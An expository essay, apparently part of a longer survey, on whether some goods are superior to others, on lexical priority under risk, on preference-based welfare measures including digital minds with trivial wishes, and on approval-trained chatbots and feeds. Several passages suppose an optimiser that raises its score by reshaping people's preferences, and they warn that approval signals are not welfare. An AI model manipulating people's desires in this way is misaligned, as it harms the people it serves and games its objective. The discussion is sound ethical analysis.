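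A hedonist who thinks that pleasures differ only in intensity and duration can still accept superiority between pleasures. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest sorting pleasures by intensity and letting the value of extra mild pleasure shrink towards zero. A century of intense pleasure could then be better than any length of mild pleasure, even when the mild period contains more pleasure in total. This still ranks kinds of pleasure, because it gives different values to equal amounts of mild and intense pleasure.

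### Gradual series

A planner could line up a long series of possible beings between humans and ants, each slightly simpler than the one before. If some number of humans is better than any number of ants, it seems that this superiority must also hold between two neighbours somewhere in the series, even though they are almost identical. Critics of superiority often argue this way, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have worked out how much of the argument is right.

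Much of it depends on a condition they call Independence: one thing is at least as good as another if and only if substituting it for the other, in any larger whole, gives a whole that is at least as good. A plain sum always meets this condition, but the earlier example, in which a reader valued h hours of any one pleasure at √h, violates it. For that reader, an hour of reading and an hour of chocolate are equally good on their own, but given 99 hours of reading and one of chocolate, swapping the chocolate for a hundredth hour of reading makes things worse.

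Suppose that in a series of three goods, a symphony, a song and a jingle, none is strongly superior to the next. Then some number of songs, say ten, is at least as good as one symphony, and some number of jingles, say ten, is at least as good as one song. If we replace each of the ten songs with ten jingles, Independence implies that no replacement makes the whole worse, so a hundred jingles are at least as good as one symphony.

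The same reasoning works for a series of any length. If there are twenty steps, and at each step ten units of the next good match one unit of the current one, then 10²⁰ units of the last good match one unit of the first. So if a symphony is strongly superior to a jingle, Independence implies that some good in the series is strongly superior to the next one.

Independence also removes the difference between weak and strong superiority. Suppose five symphonies are better than any number of jingles, but one symphony is no better than 1,000 jingles. Replace the five symphonies one at a time with 1,000 jingles each. No replacement makes the whole worse, so 5,000 jingles are at least as good as five symphonies, which contradicts the first assumption.

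Jensen proved this result in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2008), and it counts against Griffin's view. Griffin wanted enough of a higher good to beat any amount of a lower one, while a small amount of the higher good could still lose, and he wrongly thought this was possible when values simply add up. In *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (2026), Cato shows that half of Independence is enough for the proof, namely that replacing a part with something at least as good must never make the whole worse. It follows that even if the first good in a series is only weakly superior to the last, some good in between must be strongly superior to its neighbour.

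### How values can approach a limit

A believer in superiority can reject Independence, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a small example of what then becomes possible. Three goods have values of 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the one before. They call the example "maximally artificial", since real goods would hardly lose value so fast. With the symphony, song and jingle as the goods, the totals are:

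| Good | One | Two | Three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symphony | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Song | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Jingle | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One symphony is better than any number of jingles, because it has a value of 5 and the total value of the jingles never reaches 4. Yet three songs are better than a symphony, and three jingles are better than a song. So the symphony is strongly superior to the jingle, although no good in the series is strongly superior to the next one.

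Independence fails here. Three jingles are better than one song, but replacing each of three songs with three jingles lowers the total from 5.25 to just under 4.

The example shows that a higher good need not be infinitely better than a lower one, though critics of superiority often assume it must be. Riley, who reads Mill as holding that higher pleasures are infinitely more pleasant, thought that a difference in quality must either be infinite or reduce to a finite exchange rate, such as ten to one. That is true if values add up, but not if the total value of extra units approaches a limit.

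Weak superiority is harder to avoid. In the table, two symphonies are worth 7.5, which is more than any number of songs, and two songs are worth 4.5, which is more than any number of jingles. So each good is weakly superior to the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove, without using Independence, that this is no accident. They assume only that any two wholes can be compared and that "at least as good as" is transitive.

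Suppose that some number of symphonies, say two, is better than any number of jingles. If two symphonies are also better than any number of songs, the symphony is weakly superior to the song. If they aren't, some number of songs is at least as good as two symphonies. That many songs must then be better than any number of jingles, so the song is weakly superior to the jingle. In a longer series, repeating this argument one step at a time shows that at least one good is weakly superior to the next one down.

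For the planner, this means that if some number of humans is better than any number of ants, then somewhere in the series some number of one kind of creature is better than any number of a kind that is barely simpler. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave open what to conclude:

- One option is to reject superiority. If no small worsening can produce a radical difference in value, then no series of small worsenings can either, and the superiority of humans over ants disappears on reflection.
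- The other is to keep superiority and stop thinking of it as a radical difference. A good could then be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better.

They think the right choice may depend on the goods. It is hard to believe that some amount of pleasure at one intensity is better than any amount at a slightly lower intensity. They find the second option less troubling on an objective list theory, where achievement and friendship count as well as pleasure. Jensen is less hopeful. He concludes that if value isn't additive, weak superiority isn't a radical difference, which removes much of its appeal as a way to protect humans.

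Knutsson considers whether the trouble comes from treating every comparison as simply true or false. Just as losing one more hair might make it slightly truer that a man is bald, it could become gradually less true along the series that one good is superior to the next. If truth comes in degrees, the argument remains valid under the strong versions of transitivity but not under some weaker ones. Knutsson tentatively suggests that most of the strong versions are implausible but a few moderately strong ones may be acceptable, so degrees of truth don't clearly rescue superiority.

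### The Century of Ecstasy and the best things in life

Parfit imagined choosing for himself between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred more years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity, an endless life with nothing bad in it, whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. As with Haydn and the oyster, the endless life has the larger plain sum. Parfit still thought the century would give him a better life, and said no amount of the drab life's value could be as good for him.

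A limit on the total value of the drab days would give the same result. If the century is worth a million units and the first drab day is worth one, the planner could count each drab day for 0.0002 percent less than the day before. The total would never pass 500,000. But after ten thousand years a drab day would count for less than a thousandth of the first, though it felt no different. Parfit didn't want to explain his preference this way. He denied that the two lives lie on the same scale of value and held that the century is better in an essentially qualitative way.

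Parfit then applied the idea to whole populations and called the result Perfectionism. This differs from the perfectionism on which a good life consists of virtue and the use of human capacities. Parfit was concerned with what he called the best things in life: the best creative work, experiences of art and relationships between people. According to his Perfectionism, a change that destroys one of these things can make the world worse even if it brings people great net benefits.

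Parfit needed this claim to answer an argument that moves step by step through a series of populations. In the relevant steps, the best-off people lose a little while an equal number of worse-off people gain much more, and after enough steps everyone has a life barely worth living. A Perfectionist has to reject one of these steps. Parfit imagined that the first step destroys Mozart's music, the next destroys Haydn's, and later ones destroy Venice and then Verona. The best-off needn't lose much when Mozart's music is lost, because extra performances of Haydn could nearly make up for it.

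He thought a Perfectionist should object at the start, when Mozart's music disappears. It would be absurd to wait until the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* and then, to save that, refuse to help the worst-off.

Parfit admitted that it is hard to see why the best things should be worth more than any amount of the nearly best, and wrote that this view seemed to him, "at times, crazy". Cardinal Newman could believe that no amount of pain is as bad as the smallest sin because pain and sin are so different. Mozart and muzak also seem very different, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. The same is true of friendships and most other good things. Parfit was also unwilling to rank preventing great suffering below preserving great art, and avoided the problem by assuming that nobody in his examples suffers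 greatly.

The results about series make Parfit's worry precise. If some amount of Mozart is better than any amount of muzak, then somewhere in the series between them, some amount of one composer's music must be better than any amount of the next composer's. Limits like those in the symphony example would soften this conclusion, because enough hours of Haydn could still be better than a single hour of Mozart. But Parfit makes a stronger claim, that the loss of Mozart would outweigh a great benefit to other people.

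In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit returned to the problem and defended a strong form of superiority. According to *Imprecise lexical superiority and the (slightly less) Repugnant Conclusion*, his solution was that differences in quality often make two populations only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. This gives a reason to resist the proof about weak superiority, which assumes that any two wholes can be compared. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also have a version that needs only transitivity. If there is an amount of Mozart that no amount of muzak is better than, then somewhere in the series there is an amount of one composer's music that no amount of the next composer's is better than. That is easier to accept than outright superiority between neighbours, though it still puts a sharp boundary between two composers of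 almost equal merit.

### Miserable people with great art

Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, makes the different objection that a life containing great goods can also be barely worth living, if great misfortunes nearly cancel them out. Parfit's Z is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and contain only muzak and potatoes. Job, in the Bible, has a very good life until God lets him suffer. If the suffering had lasted long enough, his life as a whole would have been only just worth living, yet it would still have contained all the goods of his early years. Cinderella's life could have the same balance, with the misfortunes coming first.

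Venkatesh also imagines people with excellent lives who depend on painkillers for a chronic illness. As their dose is gradually reduced, their lives get worse until they are barely worth living. They still read the same books and love the same friends, but background pain spoils some of their enjoyment. A huge population of such people could contain more great art and more deep friendships than a small population of very happy people, and perhaps better art, since artists learn from one another.

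Venkatesh concludes that Perfectionism gives a reason to reject a vast population of drab lives, but none to reject a vast population of troubled lives with great art in them. If the best things in life were all that mattered, the vast troubled population would be better than a smaller, happier one.

This matters to a planner who gives absolute priority to the best things in life. Such a planner would no longer favour yayflies or oysters, which have neither art nor friends, over people, but may have a reason to make people less happy. In the version of the budget example that counted the resources needed to reach a life worth living, a budget of 1,000 units supported ten people with 50 units of satisfaction each or sixteen with 20 each. If all of them wrote equally good music, the planner would choose the sixteen less happy composers. Total satisfaction would fall from 500 to 320, but the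 planner would use it only to break ties.

### Small chances of a higher good

So far the planner has known what each plan will produce. In practice, almost any plan slightly changes the chances of almost any outcome, which makes absolute priority far more demanding.

Smith calls absolute priority "lexical priority" because it ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, with later letters mattering only when the earlier ones are the same. One way to model it is to give the higher good infinite value, but infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs for a patient who will die without treatment. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 percent with one drug, 1 percent with another and almost zero with the third. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor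 has no reason to prefer the safest one.

Scoring each outcome with two numbers instead of one fixes this. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), and the doctor compares the second numbers only when the first are equal. The drugs then score about (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−ε, 0), where ε is a tiny positive number, and the doctor chooses the last drug, which is the safest.

Under absolute priority, the lower good hardly ever matters. Smith imagines someone who could drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend. The drive has perhaps a one in ten million chance of killing somebody. The drive's first number is therefore slightly below zero, so it ranks below staying at home, even if the painkillers could cure a billion headaches. Two plans very rarely affect people's chances of survival in exactly the same way. A planner who gave human satisfaction absolute priority would therefore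 almost never have to consider simple beings, and would spend the whole budget on a one in a trillion chance of slightly more human satisfaction.

Standard decision theory rules out such preferences with an axiom called continuity. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, there must be some probability p at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one:

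O₂ ≈ p × O₁ + (1 − p) × O₃, with p strictly between 0 and 1

O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the best, middle and worst outcomes, and the right-hand side is a gamble that gives O₁ with probability p and O₃ otherwise. Anyone who assigns each outcome a single finite number and ranks gambles by expected value satisfies this condition.

Absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose that in O₁ a human lives and a simple being has a pleasant day, in O₂ the human lives but the simple being has no pleasant day, and in O₃ neither happens. With the human's score first, these outcomes score (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). A gamble that gives O₁ with probability p and O₃ otherwise scores (p, p). If p is below 1, the gamble is worse than O₂, because no chance of the simple being's pleasant day is worth any risk to the human. If p is 1, the gamble is better than O₂, so no p makes the two equally good.

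Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this. The usual objection is that everyone takes small risks of death for trivial gains, for example by crossing a busy street to get a bargain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, reply that this doesn't make it unreasonable to refuse such a risk. They concede that someone who always refused could lose a great deal in the long run, but say that a single refusal can be reasonable even if refusing would be foolish as a general policy. That defence may be enough for a pedestrian, but a planner or a machine applies its objective repeatedly.

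The same paper discusses Larry Temkin's example of a series of incomes that starts above a million dollars a year and falls a dollar at a time to nothing. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to be worth some risk of losing one. Combining such gambles can lead to the conclusion that a chance of one extra dollar is worth some risk of losing everything. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest rejecting the small gambles at the point where an income stops being satisfactory. Nobody can say exactly where that point is, just as nobody can say which grain must be removed for a heap of sand to stop being a heap, and they think this is why each small gamble looks acceptable.

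### Ignoring small chances

A planner could try to keep absolute priority and ignore very small chances. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, tests this idea with a donor who believes, like Parfit, that a new artistic masterpiece is worth more than any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. The donor can give money to an art school or to a charity that helps many people with such lives. None of these people is suffering greatly, so Parfit's worry about suffering doesn't arise. The donor must decide how likely a masterpiece has to be before the art school should get the money.

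If any chance of a masterpiece is enough to give the art school priority, the charity never gets anything. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if someone pays them to try, so art schools could absorb all the money there is. But no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece, so the art school would never get money on these grounds if certainty were required.

That leaves a threshold in between, such as 10 percent. Suppose the donor has $20,000 and two artists each need $10,000 to continue working. Each has a 9 percent chance of producing a masterpiece. If the donor considers each gift separately, neither reaches the threshold, so the donor should give all the money to the charity. But if the donor considers them as one gift, it has about a 17 percent chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor should support both artists.

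The donor could instead apply the threshold to a whole series of decisions. Huemer rejects a similar proposal for absolute prohibitions, using the example of criminal trials. If punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, and the threshold applies to all trials together, a large society could hardly have courts, because millions of convictions will almost certainly include a mistake even if the chance of one in each case is minute.

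Smith is more optimistic about ignoring small chances, but notes that a threshold makes the theory unstable. Suppose the planner ignores any outcome with a chance below one in five million. A pile contains ten million pills that look the same, of which one is deadly and the others cure headaches. The chance of picking the deadly pill is one in ten million, so the planner ignores it and hands over a pill. But every other pill is just as unlikely to be picked, so if the planner lists each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold and nothing is left to evaluate. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes for being abnormal rather than improbable.

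Huemer advises giving up absolute priority. If a guaranteed masterpiece has a finite weight W, a chance p of one has a weight of p × W, and the donor can compare that with what the charity would do. This removes the puzzle about one gift or two, but it returns the planner to finite weights, under which enough simple beings that need few resources outweigh any given number of humans.

Limits also work with expected values. In the symphony example, one symphony is worth 5 and any number of jingles is worth less than 4, so a planner who is certain of getting the symphony will never trade it for jingles. With a 75 percent chance, the symphony has an expected value of 3.75, less than the 3.875 that five jingles are worth. The symphony therefore beats any number of jingles only when its chance is at least 80 percent, and a planner who rarely has such good odds would often choose the jingles.

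## Counting only stated preferences

Weights, ceilings and priorities all require somebody to decide which satisfactions are better. Preference theory seems to make this unnecessary, because each person ranks their own satisfactions. If Ana would give up a week of push-pin for an evening of poetry, and Ben would do the opposite, then poetry counts for more in her life and push-pin counts for more in his. The planner needs only each person's stated preference, meaning what they say they want or rate as better, and can do without a theory of higher pleasures or a panel of judges.

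The economist John Harsanyi called the principle behind this "preference autonomy". Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes his view that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Heathwood also cites the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will.

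Defenders also have good reason to distrust anyone who offers to rank other people's pleasures. Mill's panel would have been filled with leisured people, who tend to share one another's tastes. A planner who takes everyone's word for what they want can't favour opera lovers merely because opera is respectable.

### Turning preferences into numbers

Suppose a town can build a concert hall, a museum or nothing, and Ana ranks them in that order. The planner can't add her ranking to Ben's, because a ranking doesn't show how much someone prefers one option to another. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure this by asking about gambles. For Ana, the planner gives the concert hall a utility of 1 and building nothing a utility of 0. The planner then asks her what chance of getting the concert hall, with nothing built otherwise, would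 be exactly as good as getting the museum for certain. If she answers 70 percent, the museum has a utility of 0.7 for her. Ben likes the museum best and building nothing least, so for him these have utilities of 1 and 0. He finds the concert hall exactly as good as an even chance of the museum or nothing, so it has a utility of 0.5 for him.

If Ana's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, such as continuity, she always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. But the planner could replace every utility u with au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, and the new utilities would fit her preferences equally well. Ana's 1, 0.7 and 0 could become 10, 7 and 0, or 103, 73 and 3, much as the same temperatures have different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

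The method therefore measures the strength of a preference only relative to the same person's other preferences, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. It shows that Ana prefers the museum to nothing more strongly than she prefers the concert hall to the museum. It can't show whether her preferences are stronger than Ben's, and what the town builds can depend on that.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum if Ana's scale doubles |
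|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert hall | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Museum | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling Ana's numbers doesn't change any choice she would make, but the town gets a concert hall instead of a museum.

### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

Bentham told planners to add up people's pleasures but never explained why they should. Harsanyi offered a reason in a 1955 theorem. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out the theorem's conditions for a fixed, finite group of people. In these conditions, a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each.

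- The overall ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of lotteries from better to worse for each person obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

If all three conditions hold, the overall ranking must match a weighted sum:

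W = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, and wᵢ is a positive weight.

A two-person example shows why these conditions lead us to add utilities. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Ana alone or Ben alone gets a unit of utility, and another decides whether both get a unit or neither does. Each person has an even chance of a unit in either lottery, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them. The third condition then implies that the lotteries are equally good overall. The first implies that the value of each lottery is the average value of its two outcomes. So the value of Ana alone getting a unit plus the value of Ben alone getting one equals the value of both getting one plus the value of neither getting one. If we set the value of neither getting one at zero, the value of both getting one is the sum of the values of Ana alone getting one and Ben alone getting one.

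The third condition implies that the two tosses are equally good, even though one always leaves Ana and Ben equal and the other never does. Greaves notes that people who think equality matters for its own sake have a principled reason to reject that condition.

The argument doesn't fix the value of Ana's unit relative to Ben's. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy the theorem, and so do weights of 1,000 and 1. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* (2018) reports that this was one of the economist Amartya Sen's main objections. He argued that nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions. For example, if the planner doubles Ana's scale and halves her weight, W stays the same. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that outside expected utility theory, we can often identify both the utilities and the weights. That might tell us how much weight an existing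 social ranking gives each person, but the planner would still have to decide which ranking to adopt.

Harsanyi also proposed that a moral judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. To do this, the judge already needs a common scale for comparing being Ana with a concert hall to being Ben with a museum, so equal chances alone don't give people's preferences equal weight.

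Sen and the economist John Weymark also doubted whether these utilities measure welfare even within one life. The museum might do Ana only half as much good as the concert hall, and she may have answered 70 percent because she dislikes risk. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so he was entitled to give them one. But Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum.

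### A thousand minds and a red button

A planner who doesn't want to judge how much each person's wishes matter might put everyone's preferences on the same scale, from 0 for their worst available outcome to 1 for their best. This looks fair in the way "one person, one vote" does, and nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel more strongly than others.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could build digital minds whose wishes are trivially easy to fulfil. Such a mind might want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. Suppose a thousand programs want only for someone to press the button, but pressing it would destroy everything one woman has worked for, which is the worst outcome she faces.

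| | The programs | The woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The planner presses the button. The woman's utility couldn't exceed 1 even if she had a thousand other hopes that depended on the outcome, so two programs would be enough to outweigh her.

Other ways of giving everyone an equal say don't help much here. The planner could rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the possible outcomes. If there are four outcomes, and someone presses the button in two of them, each program has utilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the woman's utilities are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, equalising the variance stretches her scale by about a third, so she has 1.34 units at stake against the programs' thousand.

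The common scale also makes the budget example much worse for humans. A program that wants there to be at least fourteen stars scores 1 as soon as it starts running. If each program uses 1 unit of resource, a budget of 1,000 units supports 1,000 programs, which score 1,000 in total. The same budget supports ten humans, who score only 10 in total even if they get everything they want. When the planner was adding up units of satisfaction, the simple beings' total was only twice the humans'. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't support giving the planner credit for new minds, but a preference theorist who adds up fulfilled preferences across all beings does give that credit.

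These minds may not need to feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on theories that tie belief and desire to behaviour, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have both. Shulman and Bostrom worry that methods based on equal say could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would count a system as having desires only if attributing desires to it explained its behaviour better than treating it as an artefact. This test probably excludes the thermostat, but it might admit a program that makes elaborate plans to reach a red button.

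Some preference theorists exclude unreasonable wishes. This would rule out the wish about the button, but it would also rank one kind of satisfaction above another. Others count a wish only if the person endorses having it, or if it comes with emotions such as joy and stress. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet these requirements. It could even want love, knowledge and achievement, and virtual reality could supply close analogues using very few resources.

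The planner could instead weight preferences by how strongly a being feels them. This would protect the woman from unfeeling programs, but it requires a measure much like Bentham's intensity, and an engineer could design minds with very strong feelings. The planner could also set the weights by what each party could get through bargaining. A powerless program would then get very little, but so would an infant. Shulman and Bostrom write that this comes "perilously close" to might makes right.

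### What people say and what they choose

Economists and AI researchers often infer what people want from what they choose or click on, which they call revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of doing this in machine learning, known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

P(c) is the probability that someone chooses option c, U(c) is its expected utility for them, and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the option with the highest expected utility.

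Suppose Ana goes to a concert on 73 percent of her free evenings and to a museum on the rest. In this model, β times the difference in utility is then about 1. She may have a mild preference and choose carefully (a difference of 1 and a β of 1), or have a strong preference and choose carelessly (a difference of 10 and a β of 0.1). Her choices fit even a negative β, which would mean that she prefers museums and systematically picks what she wants less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out such absurd hypotheses. The researcher also has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

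Choices also depend on what is available. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) describes a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because she believes, with good reason, that she would otherwise be homeless. Her choice shows that she prefers the marriage to homelessness, but it doesn't show that she is well off. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. A smoker who lights a cigarette every morning without any enthusiasm wants it in the first, behavioural sense, which is the only sense a record of choices can establish.

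Asking people fills some of these gaps, since the woman can say that she would rather have a safe home and the smoker can say that he wishes he could stop. But people can't ask for things they have never heard of. Baber imagines a student who signs up for Spanish but would have preferred Sanskrit if she had known it existed. Answers can also change with the wording of a question, and people who know that the planner will add up the answers have a reason to exaggerate. Infants and most animals can't state preferences at all, while a designer can make a program print a request any number of times.

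People also state wishes that a planner may not want to fulfil. If ten bullies would enjoy seeing a classmate humiliated, their preferences could outweigh the classmate's. Preference theorists often exclude sadistic wishes for this reason. Most people would agree with excluding them, but the planner then no longer leaves all the ranking to the people who hold the preferences.

### People who have learned to expect little

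The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that has shifted to fit poor options. His model was the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this change happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. A planner who counts only stated preferences would count no loss of welfare from keeping the fox away from the grapes, because he no longer says he wants them.

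Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised this as an objection to using people's satisfaction as a guide to helping the poor. In a passage Baber quotes, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

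Suppose a planner had surveyed the women before the awareness programme, and they rated their lives 7 out of 10 as they were and 8 if they had a well. An equal number of people in a rich suburb rated theirs 5 as they were and 8 if they had a swimming pool. The pool would add three points per person and the well only one, so the planner would build the pool. The planner would also have a reason to cancel the programme, because the women's discontent, according to Nussbaum, went "way up" afterwards.

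Baber replies that the women preferred clean water all along. To prefer one thing to another, on this view, is to be disposed to choose it given the relevant information, whether or not one feels any longing for it. The women needed to know what was possible, not to have someone correct their values. Baber says much the same about Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's examples, who hauls bricks at a kiln for very low pay and doesn't protest. Baber suggests that she ranks her options like this:

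1. A better job, with no frustration.
2. Her current job, with no frustration.
3. Her current job, with frustration.

Jayamma can't get the first, so she settles for avoiding the third. Preference theory can then explain why she is badly off and why someone should offer her a better job. Baber adds that Nussbaum assumed Jayamma had no sense of being wronged without discussing with her what rights she believed she had.

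This is a strong defence of preference theory, but it doesn't help a planner who relies on what people say. On Baber's account, the women's rating of the well was a poor guide to their preferences. The planner has to find out what the women would choose if they knew more, which is a deliberated preference.

A planner could instead discount some preferences because of how people came to have them, but adaptation isn't always bad. Nussbaum gives the example of a child who gives up an impossible wish to fly like a bird and so avoids a lifetime of frustration. To distinguish this child from the women in the village, Nussbaum thinks we need an account of the central goods that people have a right to expect. Such an account would presumably include clean water but not flying. A planner who uses it to decide whose contentment to trust is again ranking kinds of satisfaction.

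In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) argues that this can be disrespectful in two ways. A government could force people to live according to the list, which would stop them acting on their own convictions. Nussbaum avoids this by asking governments to provide opportunities that people are free to decline. But a government can also refuse to recognise a person's preferences as valuable because they conflict with the list, even if it forces nothing on her. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's account still does this.

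Terlazzo doesn't conclude that planners should accept every preference at face value, since people's acceptance of deprivation is at best weak evidence in favour of that deprivation. An optional well seems a good compromise when money is plentiful. But if the women had asked for a shrine and the planner could afford only one project, building the well would override their judgement, even though nobody had to drink from it.

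### The man who counts grass

Preferences can also look worthless when nobody is deprived. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to other people. But if the man naturally enjoys only this, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

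Rawls would be surprised to meet such a man because he claims that people generally prefer more complex uses of their abilities, a claim Saunders used in defending Mill. Rawls calls this the Aristotelian Principle and presents it as a psychological tendency, perhaps with an evolutionary origin, rather than a judgement about which activities are worthwhile. If he is right, a planner who simply gives people what they want will end up supporting music, science and chess without ranking them above push-pin.

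This may be the best reason to think that preference theory is safe among humans. But an engineer designing new minds need not give them the same tendency. A planner maximising fulfilled preferences would favour a being that wants only to count grass, because a lawn is all it needs.

Heathwood describes how a defender can accept the case by holding that the grass-counter is no worse off for having an unusual desire, though other people may still criticise the desire on moral or aesthetic grounds. That seems reasonable for one man, but it is harder to accept when the planner is choosing between a city of grass-counters and a city of ordinary people, because the criticism then has no effect on total welfare.

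### Wishes that the optimiser can change

Rawls stipulated that nobody could change the grass-counter. But an optimiser that can change people's preferences may raise its score by making people want what they already have or can easily get, instead of improving the world. If a musician longs for an audience and can't find one, giving her an intense desire to count grass might take fewer resources than filling a concert hall.

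Parfit made a similar point with an example that Heathwood recounts. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have a supply. Suppose that each morning's injection fulfils a desire worth 5 units, while your frustrated wish not to be an addict subtracts 1 unit a day. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that you gain 4 units a day. Parfit thought few people would accept the offer.

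Preference theorists have suggested several ways to restrict which desires count. One is to count only desires that people want to have, but Heathwood objects that this leaves out animals and people who never reflect on their desires. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole or large parts of it, although some people have no such desires. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person, which would exclude cravings for things that don't.

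These repairs work for the drug Parfit described. But a more capable optimiser could make the addict find the drug appealing, feel glad to be an addict and want a whole life organised around injections. The new preferences would pass all three tests.

The planner also has to decide which preferences to use when judging a change. Becoming a grass-counter would be a disaster by the musician's present preferences, but a complete success by the preferences she would have afterwards. Counting only present preferences would protect her, but it would also hold people to wishes they have outgrown. In one of Heathwood's examples, a man has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but comes to dread it as the day approaches. It would be strange to make him jump because he used to want to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it unclear what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned with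 a person whose preferences change or conflict.

A defender can answer that only some ways of changing people's minds are legitimate. The programme in Andhra Pradesh gave women information, whereas an injection bypasses a person's judgement. This distinction concerns how people acquire a preference, so the planner doesn't have to rank what they end up wanting. The planner could also forbid the optimiser to change anyone's preferences without their informed consent. The musician would presumably refuse, while the women could agree to hear about wells and health workers without knowing what they would want afterwards.

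A consent requirement protects people who already have preferences, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from building a mind that wants only fourteen stars, because the mind can't be asked for consent before it exists.

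## What happened when AI systems and feeds were trained on approval

The planner in the earlier examples knows how much satisfaction every plan will produce. A company that runs a chatbot or a social media feed doesn't, so it counts what it can record. Chatbot developers record which of two answers a person prefers, whether users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and how much they use the product. Social media companies record clicks, likes, replies and time spent. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

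Approval is a convenient word for all these signals, although people sometimes reply to a post because they hate it. None of the signals measures pleasure. They don't express considered preferences either, because people usually give them within seconds, before they know how things will turn out.

### From comparisons to a reward

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe the basic method for chatbots. People compare candidate responses and say which they prefer, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The standard version has five steps:

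1. The developer starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
3. A human rater marks the answer they prefer.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number, with higher numbers for the answers that raters prefer.
5. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

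The fourth step turns approval into a quantity. The usual formula is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. This is the Boltzmann formula that described Ana's evenings out, with two options and β set to 1.

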